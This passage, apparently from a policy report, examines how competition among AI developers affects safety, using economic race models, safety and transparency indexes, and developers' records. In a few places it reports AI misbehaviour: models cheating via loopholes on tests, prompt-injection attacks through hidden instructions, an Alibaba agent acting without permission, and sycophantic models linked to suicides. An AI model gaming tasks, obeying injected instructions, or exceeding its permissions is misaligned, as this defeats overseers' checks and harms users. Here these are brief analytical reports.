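Here m is the leader's research speed at any moment divided by what it would have been without the change. Halving the computing power gives m = √0.5, or about 0.71, and t is about 22 months. The leader finishes four months late but about eight months before the rival. If its lead had been two months, it would have finished about two months after the rival.

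In return, the leader devotes six times as much of its computing power to safety. Gan assumes that half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so learning becomes about 72 percent faster (0.5 + 0.5 × √6 ≈ 1.72). He also assumes, adapting a judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of losing control from 75 to 40 percent. These numbers illustrate how valuable a lead might be, but they don't measure the danger.

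A long lead is also different from a small number of developers. A leader with nine competitors has plenty of time if they are all a year behind, but a leader with only one has almost none if that competitor is about level. Merging the third and fourth developers would not change the lead unless the new company became a stronger challenger, which would shorten it. If followers can match the best model in about six months, as Goldstein and Salib claim, the lead is short however many developers there are.

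The leader also has to want to use its time for safety. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's prospectus discloses that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. But thezvi interprets the same document to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, wants the whole industry to slow down, and will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Even a developer with $131 billion apparently does not consider its position secure enough for a long delay.

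### Fewer developers to secure and persuade

Every developer with a frontier model has to protect it from theft, and inspectors have to visit each developer. Each developer also decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Trout connects this to the unilateralist's curse, which can arise even among people with good intentions. If several people can each take a harmful action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. He imagines a founder who believes he has worked out how to control superhuman AI, ignores the few outsiders who know about his work, and releases the AI.

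Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed agreement to delay such models. If their decisions are independent, the chances for the whole industry are:

| Developers | At least one releases a dangerous model | All accept the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 81% |
| 5 | 23% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |

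The first set of percentages would also apply to theft if each developer had a 5 percent chance of having its model stolen.

Real developers would influence one another. If they shared test results, one developer's warning could correct another's mistake, and the risk would rise more slowly as developers were added. A developer might also be more willing to join an agreement once its main rivals had joined. The 5 percent figure could be too low for a sole developer, which has nobody to point out its errors. If its chance of a mistake were 25 percent, five developers that check one another would be slightly safer. The number of developers is also an imperfect guide to the number of places that need protection, since one large developer may run its model in data centres belonging to several cloud providers.

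With fewer developers, each also has a larger stake in the industry's reputation. Trout compares AI with nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American industry. If a disaster at one developer would cost the industry $100 billion in future profits, each of two equal developers would lose $50 billion, while each of ten would lose $10 billion. The two therefore have more reason to be careful and to watch each other. But all ten would still benefit from preventing the disaster, and could gain by sharing safety methods even with the weakest among them.

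### A single project

The most extreme version of this view would combine the leading developers into one project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. The commission wanted to stay ahead of China, but there is also a safety case for a national project. It would end the race between domestic developers, pool their safety researchers and leave one organisation to protect and inspect. By combining their chips, it might also gain a longer lead over other countries. In an international version, several governments would share control, perhaps on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

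The research organisation Forethought questions the benefits of a national project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western developers would end the race among them, but it might alarm China and speed up the race between countries. A single project could get better security from the government than companies have now, but foreign spies might try harder to break into such an obvious target. The government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

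Forethought's most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power by putting the most capable AI under one chain of command. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a similar situation in their work on coups. Employees who objected would have no rival developer to join. Forethought is less certain how a single project would affect racing and security, and favours safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several.

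The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put competition between developers or states and the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks over the next five years. On average, they gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures. With practical measures in place, their estimate for competition fell to 10 percent or less, but their estimate for centralised power stayed above 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Still, the panel seems to have thought that competition would be easier to control than centralised power, which counts against reducing competition in ways that centralise power.

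An international project would reduce the danger that one government uses the technology against everyone else. It would also give more governments access to secrets they could leak, and require them to agree on when to release a model or stop a dangerous experiment. A merger of either kind would be hard to undo. Separate developers can still combine later if the danger grows, but a government that regretted creating a single project would have to divide the project's staff, chips and models among new organisations, and the project's leaders would have strong reasons to resist.

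## What economic models say about adding a competitor

Supporters and opponents of a more open market disagree about how developers would respond to one more rival. Economic models can show the conditions under which an extra rival would make developers more careful or more reckless, but they cannot measure the actual response. The models give opposite results because they make different assumptions about who gains from speed, who suffers from an accident and what customers can see.

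### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, which depends on its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chooses 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

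How much risk a team will take to win depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a winner with safety s gets a payoff of s and each loser gets (1 − e)s, where e is enmity.

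Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3. It gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing, so it has no reason to cut. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just below 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. The leader therefore stops at 0.6. In general:

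winner's safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

An extra team increases the risk because it makes a close race more likely. If the capabilities of n teams fall at random between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster is:

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

When μ equals e, the risk is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. When μ is twice e, a longer version of the formula gives 42, 53 and 67 percent. The race is safer in that case because differences in skill matter more, so a team gains less by taking risks.

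The number of teams matters here only because it affects the lead. A leader that is far enough ahead chooses full safety even with 20 rivals, which supports the earlier point that a long lead is different from a small number of developers.

According to *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a team makes this choice only once, so its rival cannot respond later by speeding up or slowing down.

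### How much delay a developer will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model. It reuses the 18-month scenario from Gan's work on research budgets, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Each developer now chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Five percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

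A slower developer has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the danger of the model it already has. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the risk.

Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, H, which is the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could occur. A rate of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A hazard of 0.12 gives a probability of about 11 percent, and a hazard of about 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

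Four numbers determine how much delay a developer will accept:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving future profits a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- k measures how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5.
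- p is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. Each developer keeps the remaining value of its own business whether it wins or loses.

Gan makes the prize three times as valuable as one developer's own business, so p = 3/(3 + N). As developers join, p falls because each adds a business to the total while the prize stays the same.

Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every developer took one more month. A developer that slows down alone achieves only V/N, since its own model is responsible for only one Nth of the hazard. It pays r for the delay, and its worse chance of winning costs it another k(N − 1)p/N. It therefore accepts the month only if:

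V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that the extra month has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

With three developers, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. If the risk of catastrophe were 75 percent, a developer would refuse a month's delay unless it lowered that risk to about 73 percent or less. Each developer keeps increasing its research until the value of another month's delay reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

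| Developers | p | Hurdle per month | Computing used for capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

An additional developer raises the hurdle because each developer then counts a smaller fraction of the danger it causes and has one more rival from which it could take the prize. The fall in p offsets only part of this increase. A fifth developer does not change the modelled risk, because four developers already put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capabilities.

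If a common rule set the same research share for every developer, none could get ahead, so the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry. Together they would accept any month of delay that cut the hazard by at least r, or 0.25 percent. The race would then take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6 percent. A rule that could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months would leave a risk of 47 percent.

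### What Gan's numbers depend on

The inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, assumes values for the prize and the discount rate, and chooses k so that three developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for developers to work at that speed, but it cannot confirm that competition makes real developers do so.

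The results change a lot if the starting risk is lower. If a race at full speed has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for three developers is 1.7 percent instead of 8.3 percent, and a common rule would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, no value of k produces the assumed race. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, but Gan argues that the risk in a fast race should be higher than these general estimates.

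Developers in the model race at full speed only when the prize depends on speed and each developer ignores some of the danger from its own research. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Gan removes these two causes of racing in each order and averages the results. On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, or 44 percent with the lower starting risk of 25 percent.

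Each new developer also brings its own chips and takes none from the others, so adding a fourth gives the industry a third more computing power.

Finally, Gan divides the hazard by the number of developers, so four developers working at a given speed are no more dangerous than two. This isolates the effect of a rival on behaviour but ignores the danger added by another frontier model. He therefore also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdles for two, three, four and five developers are then about 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent. Each developer races hardest when there are three. Five developers work at the same pace as two, but together they produce two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, the total risk rises with each added developer, even when individual effort falls.

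### Open publication, pledges and audits

Gan also finds that the race disappears if every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. The developers then share one frontier, and research by any of them moves them all forward.

If one of three equal developers did extra research and kept the results to itself, it would get the whole benefit of arriving earlier but cause only a third of the extra danger that would follow if all three sped up. If it publishes everything, its work moves the shared frontier by only a third as much as if all three had done the same. The time it saves and the danger it causes are then both a third of the industry's total, so the thirds cancel out. It also gains no lead over the others. The hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule, and the developers slow down to the same pace without being forced to.

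Real publication would fall well short of this. If a developer waited three months before publishing, it would keep a three-month head start, which at Gan's value of k improves its odds against a rival by about 25 percent. It could also do some research in secret. Gan leaves out the fact that foreign rivals would read the findings too. He also counts only catastrophes in which an AI system fails or escapes control, so the model does not cover criminals who could use the published findings.

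A pledge by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The pledge would lower the risk to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that bound all three. How the others respond also depends on the number of developers. When the developers are about level and the prize has the size Gan assumes, a little restraint by one of two developers gives the other a reason to slow down. With three developers, it makes no immediate difference to the others, and with four, it gives them a reason to speed up.

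Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Because the accord lets each developer choose its own speed, it does not change the hurdle, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race in his model.

Audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work. If they led every developer to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the developers would put the rest into capabilities. The same safety share under a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but the developers would respond by speeding up, which would raise it to 66 percent. Gan does not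 model how well the audits would work.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A new competitor may draw on the same supply of chips and researchers as existing firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its portion between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when there are more firms, each puts a larger share of its portion into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

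Real cases of entry probably fall between this assumption and Gan's. Elon Musk brought new money into the industry when he founded xAI, but while chips are scarce, a new developer gets them by outbidding other developers. Jensen and co-authors have separately modeled how the price of computing power affects safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect to lose and race anyway. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion, and a 60 percent chance of earning the winner $300 billion. With N equal firms, each one's expected gain in billions of dollars is:

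0.6 × 300/N − 0.4 × 100 = 180/N − 40

If four firms race, each expects to gain $5 billion, but if a fifth joins, each expects to lose $4 billion. A firm that drops out while the others continue gives up its chance at the prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe, so it expects to lose $40 billion. All five therefore keep racing, although each would be better off if nobody did. In the full model, the danger also rises with the number of firms, which this example leaves out.

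Pressure to keep up with rivals could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support rules for the whole industry because common limits would relieve that pressure. A company can therefore sincerely want such rules and also benefit from them.

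More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous also depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a small industry and reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

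An additional competitor does not always make this race worse. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more cautious. They also expect that if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety work, its rivals will slow down. Gan is less optimistic about such commitments because, in his model, rivals' responses depend on the size of the prize and the number of developers.

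### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release an AI system whose safety is uncertain. It compares competing firms with firms that choose release dates together to maximise joint profit, and finds that competition can cause two opposite mistakes.

Competing firms can release too early in order to be first, or wait too long so that a rival takes the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. For example, two firms might have similar medical systems. The first to release can expect to lose $30 million from undiscovered faults, which the other can then correct in its own system without bearing those losses. If being first is worth only $20 million, each firm prefers to wait, and patients may go without a useful system. If it is worth $100 million, both have a reason to rush.

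A rush is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. One plausible reason is that a cautious firm then gains less by waiting. Normally it has a chance to take over the market if its rival's system fails, but if both systems have the same fault, its own product fails too. Kim and colleagues found shared errors among accurate language models, which suggest that this could be a real problem.

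### When two rivals hold back

The firms in Armstrong and colleagues' model make one choice and cannot respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI would if the firms developed it at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

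Whether they race depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how much it pays. Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, and b the rate at which its rival's full-speed development reduces that profit. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the danger beyond the safety limit is a constant rate of disaster, the outcomes are:

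| Rate of disaster | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | The firms cannot keep up joint restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or joint restraint can last |
| Above (1 − g)a | Restraint can last, but a permanent race cannot |

Suppose a is 2 percent a month, b is 1 percent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 1 percent a month. If both keep to the pace of safety research, they grow by 0.5 percent. Restraint is therefore not worthwhile, even for the two firms together, if the rate of disaster is below 0.5 percent a month.

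Above 1 percent a month, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the profit it gives up. Between 0.5 and 1 percent, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. Both race if they expect a race, but if each expects the other to hold back for as long as it does the same, both can hold back and earn more than they would by racing.

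Firms can show restraint even if one starts ahead. The leader can keep to a safe pace while its rival catches up, and then both advance as fast as safety research does. But if safety research is far behind, the leader may keep racing, because a pause would cost it too much profit and still leave it exposed to the danger of the model it already has.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, six months after developing it, the firm could race for six months before they noticed. In the example above, it would build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When the danger is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten that delay.

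Knowing about rivals increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes restraint easier here, because firms can respond to what they learn. A firm that learns its rival is close but cannot respond has a reason to take more risks. If it can match the rival's restraint and respond to any attempt to speed up, the same knowledge gives both firms a reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, so a disaster that mainly hurt other people would do less to restrain the firms. They also study only two firms. Their results show that rivals can restrain each other without government help, but not how many rivals could do so.

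### When businesses pay for a model's mistakes

The race models have no customers who care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines ordinary errors, such as offensive answers or bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. One supplier provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. Each business faces fines or a damaged reputation for its own accidents. Both the supplier and the businesses can make the AI model safer with additional training.

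In this model, competition pushes the businesses towards safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Each agency ignores the profit its rivals lose, so together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the amount of safety training halves the remaining cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that three agencies each want about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximise that total. Five agencies each want about 1.9 times as much.

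The comparison with industry profit can mislead because more competitors also leave each agency with fewer sales to protect. In the same example, the amount of safety training each agency wants falls by about 8 percent when a third agency joins the first two, and by about 20 percent when there are five. Competition makes the agencies spend more than they would if they coordinated, but adding an agency can still reduce what each one spends.

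A supplier's safety training helps every business that uses its model, but the supplier has to negotiate fees with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost the supplier $30 million and save each of ten businesses $5 million. The total benefit is $50 million, but if the supplier can collect only 40 percent of it, it gets $20 million and does not do the training. The businesses would be willing to pay more together, but they don't end up doing so when each negotiates separately.

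An additional business customer makes the supplier's safety work more profitable, because one more firm benefits from it. With enough customers, the supplier may do so much safety work that the businesses stop doing any of their own. Total safety training can therefore fall at first as more businesses compete, then rise later.

Adding another model supplier has less effect. Tsoy finds that with several suppliers and costly switching, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. If switching were free, the suppliers would undercut one another until none made a profit, and they would leave the market. This suggests that competition among a model's users matters more for everyday errors than competition among developers, though the result comes from a brief extension of the main model.

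Safety demands can also affect who enters. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study a developer that has to balance how well its model performs against how safe it is. Even with unlimited data, it cannot be best at both. If L is the loss in safety from training for performance alone, and the public tolerates a loss of at most T, the smallest possible loss in performance is:

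(√L − √T)², or zero if T is at least L

If L is 1, an established developer under close scrutiny, with T at 0.25, gives up at least 0.25 in performance, while a newcomer that attracts less attention, with T at 0.64, gives up only 0.04 if it has enough data. The newcomer can therefore match the established developer's performance with a technically weaker training effort, which makes entry easier. But customers who switch to it may be getting a less safe model. If the same limit applied to both, the newcomer would lose this advantage and would still have to pay the fixed costs of safety from a smaller income.

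### Why the models disagree

Gan and Tsoy both model companies that try to take business from each other. In Gan's model, developers win business by arriving early, so competition makes them hurry. Competition makes businesses spend more on safety than they would under coordination in Tsoy's model, because they win business by having fewer accidents. Which result applies depends on three assumptions.

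**Who bears the harm.** The businesses in Tsoy's model invest in safety because accidents cost them money. In the numerical example, they would do half as much safety training if they paid for only a quarter of the harm, and none if they paid for none of it, however many of them competed. If the law moved part of their existing liability to the supplier, the supplier would charge higher fees and safety investment would stay the same, but adding liability could increase it. In the race models, a catastrophe hurts every developer, so each has some reason for caution, but developers don't consider what everyone else would lose. A developer whose AI helps a criminal shut down a hospital may lose very little, so it has less reason to be careful than the companies in either kind of economic model.

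In Gan's model, developers fall behind with every month they spend on caution because nobody rewards them for it. If customers valued a month of careful work as highly as a month's lead, a developer could take the extra month without hurting its chances. The contest term would then drop out of the hurdle, leaving Nr, or 0.75 percent for three developers. Gan's risk for a race without the contest is 12 percent. Customers may come close to rewarding care in this way for everyday errors, but for rare disasters they would have to rely on outside tests.

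**What the winner gains.** With three developers, halving k cuts the risk in Gan's model from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one developer would achieve. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value has almost the same effect. Bova and colleagues examine a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away much of an enormous profit from AI. In the example where the leader is 0.3 ahead, if the winner gives away half the prize and the teams value donated money at 80 percent of money they keep, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. That is less than the lead, so the leader chooses full safety. The promise has to be credible, though, and a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to break it.

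Opening the market can therefore raise or lower risk. It may add developers, which raises N, but it may also make it easier for customers to move to a better model later, which lowers k because arriving first no longer settles who leads. With four developers instead of three but k half as large, Gan's hurdle would fall from 8.3 percent to about 5.8 percent, and each developer would race less hard. Conversely, if personal agents locked customers in and raised k by about 70 percent, two developers would face the same hurdle as three do in Gan's main case.

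## What AI developers' records show about size, rivalry and safety

Economic models disagree about the effect of an extra competitor, so this section examines what developers have done. If safety needs scale, richer developers are likely to publish better safety policies, test more and disclose more. If rivalry makes developers careless, they are likely to loosen their own rules when competitors get close and rarely hold back a model they could sell.

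### How two indexes score developers

Seven independent experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The indicators cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential safety refers to plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

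The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine developers answered. The experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew well, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, then averaged them within each area and across the six areas. Anthropic's letters were B+, B, B-, B-, C+ and D+:

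(3.3 + 3.0 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 1.3) / 6 = 2.55

Its published score is 2.66, a little higher because the institute apparently rounds each average down to the next letter.

Some of the indicators are weak guides to safety. One is whether a developer answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe, which a company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to sign. The experts were free to give these little weight. A more serious problem is that a secretive developer can look the same as a careless one. The institute acknowledges this, and that it cannot verify what companies report.

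*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure alone, using 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model and its risks, and 36 on its use and effects. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then add or correct information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

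The index weights every item equally, so a figure for water use counts as much as a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Scores also depend heavily on how much effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the other six, whose reports the researchers had to compile from public documents.

### Do larger developers score better?

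In the table, "group" means a company with large businesses besides AI models. The last column uses Wan and colleagues' three clusters, which have average scores of 78, 36 and 15 out of 100.

| Developer | Type of company | Safety score and grade, 2026 | Transparency cluster, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading specialist | 2.66 (C+) | Middle |
| OpenAI | Leading specialist | 2.28 (C) | Middle |
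| Google DeepMind | Part of a large group | 2.01 (C) | Middle |
| Meta | Large group | 1.32 (D+) | Middle |
| Z.ai | Smaller specialist | 0.88 (D-) | Not scored |
| Alibaba | Large group | 0.87 (D-) | Middle |
| xAI | Specialist with a rich owner | 0.65 (F) | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | Smaller specialist | 0.47 (F) | Middle |
| Mistral | Smaller specialist | 0.33 (F) | Bottom |
| Amazon | Large group | Not graded | Middle |
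| IBM | Large group | Not graded | Top |
| AI21 Labs | Smaller specialist | Not graded | Top |
| Writer | Smaller specialist | Not graded | Top |
| Midjourney | Smaller specialist | Not graded | Bottom |

The two leading specialists average 2.47 on safety, the three large groups 1.40 and the three smaller specialists 0.56. No small developer earned a good grade, which fits the claim that safety needs scale. But among the richer developers, wealth explains very little of the difference in scores. Meta is much richer than Anthropic but scored half as high. Alibaba did no better than the far smaller Z.ai. xAI failed despite its wealthy backing, and the experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

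The kinds of work that developers neglect also suggest that money is not the main obstacle. If it were, small developers would fall behind on expensive tests but keep up with cheap paperwork. Yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have not published a safety framework, which takes a few people and little computing power to write, and neither has the much larger Alibaba. None of the nine developers, however rich, ran human uplift trials on the model the institute assessed. These trials measure how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

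A developer may lack a framework for more innocent reasons. One whose models are well behind the frontier may have less to fear from them, and Chinese developers are subject to binding state rules that partly replace voluntary policies. The institute gave its experts a summary of those rules so they would not judge Chinese companies by American practices. The sample is also small, and the institute chose developers mainly for their capabilities, so a careful small developer without a leading model would not appear in it.

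Large developers do have stronger outside testing than small ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have partnerships with external testers and pay people who report faults, and all three got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta did slightly worse, and the other five gave the experts little to assess. But the testers' independence is limited even at the top three. OpenAI and Google pay some of their testers, and almost no developer allows independent outside review of its own safety evaluations.

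A large safety staff may also lack the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over release decisions.

Size matters even less for transparency. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, but the small developers AI21 Labs and Writer came next, ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia could easily afford to prepare a report but declined to take part. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. None of the top three competes to build the most capable model, so they may also have fewer valuable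 secrets to protect.

Neither index is enough to tell whether large developers protect their models from theft better than small ones do. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on protecting trained models because companies rarely disclose it.

### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves are a useful check, because a developer with good documents can still release a bad product. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a tracker of 17 such tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its first results. One test measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

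Google did much better on another test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate in the test. The highest was 94.3 percent, against an open-weight model from Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the industry.

These results roughly agree with the safety grades for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and large companies again appear at both the top and the bottom. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon come from the same company with the same resources, so the difference in their results must come from how Google trained and tested each model, or from what each test measures. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, which still got a bad result. The tracker also shows that a small evaluator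 can expose faults at the largest companies.

### Failures at large developers

Large developers have had serious failures. According to the Future of Life Institute, people used xAI's Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors. A jury reached a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and in one case they allege that the company removed safeguards over time. Google faces similar suits over the chatbots of Character.ai, a startup whose technology it licensed in 2024. The claims against OpenAI and Google remain allegations.

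An Alibaba AI agent also acted without permission. The institute's experts thought the company had handled this properly, and credited it with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

Scale did not prevent these failures, but the failures do not show that smaller developers would have done better. If a developer has 500 million users and its product seriously harms one in 10 million, it will have 50 victims, while a developer with 5 million users and a product ten times as dangerous will have 5. The larger developer will attract more lawsuits and press coverage, even though its product is safer, because it has more victims and more money to compensate them.

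Good test results do not rule out harm. One of the institute's experts pointed out that some of the worst known cases, such as suicides, involve sycophantic models. OpenAI had one of the better records on safety benchmarks but got only a C for current harms because the experts also considered its past incidents.

### Rules that depend on competitors

Several developers' safety policies take competitors into account. The institute's experts reported that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. They also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In *AI companies retreat from safety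 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with something durable.

Such clauses are the clearest written evidence that rivalry affects safety decisions, because developers say in advance that it will. They also become more dangerous as the number of developers grows. Suppose a clause lets a developer relax a safety standard if any rival abandons it, and each rival has a 95 percent chance of keeping to it for a year. The chance that the standard still binds the developer after a year is 0.95², or 90 percent, with two rivals, and 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, with eight, the number each developer in the index has. Real clauses may be narrower, for instance by counting only rivals with equally capable models.

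Conditional promises let two rivals hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the experts thought the existing clauses had the opposite effect. No developer has to apply its rules strictly when its competitors do not, so each has an excuse to wait for the others, and the least careful company can set the standard for everyone.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies alone do not support so harsh a reading, because they allow companies to relax rules but do not show that the companies plan to.

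### Anthropic's pause pledge

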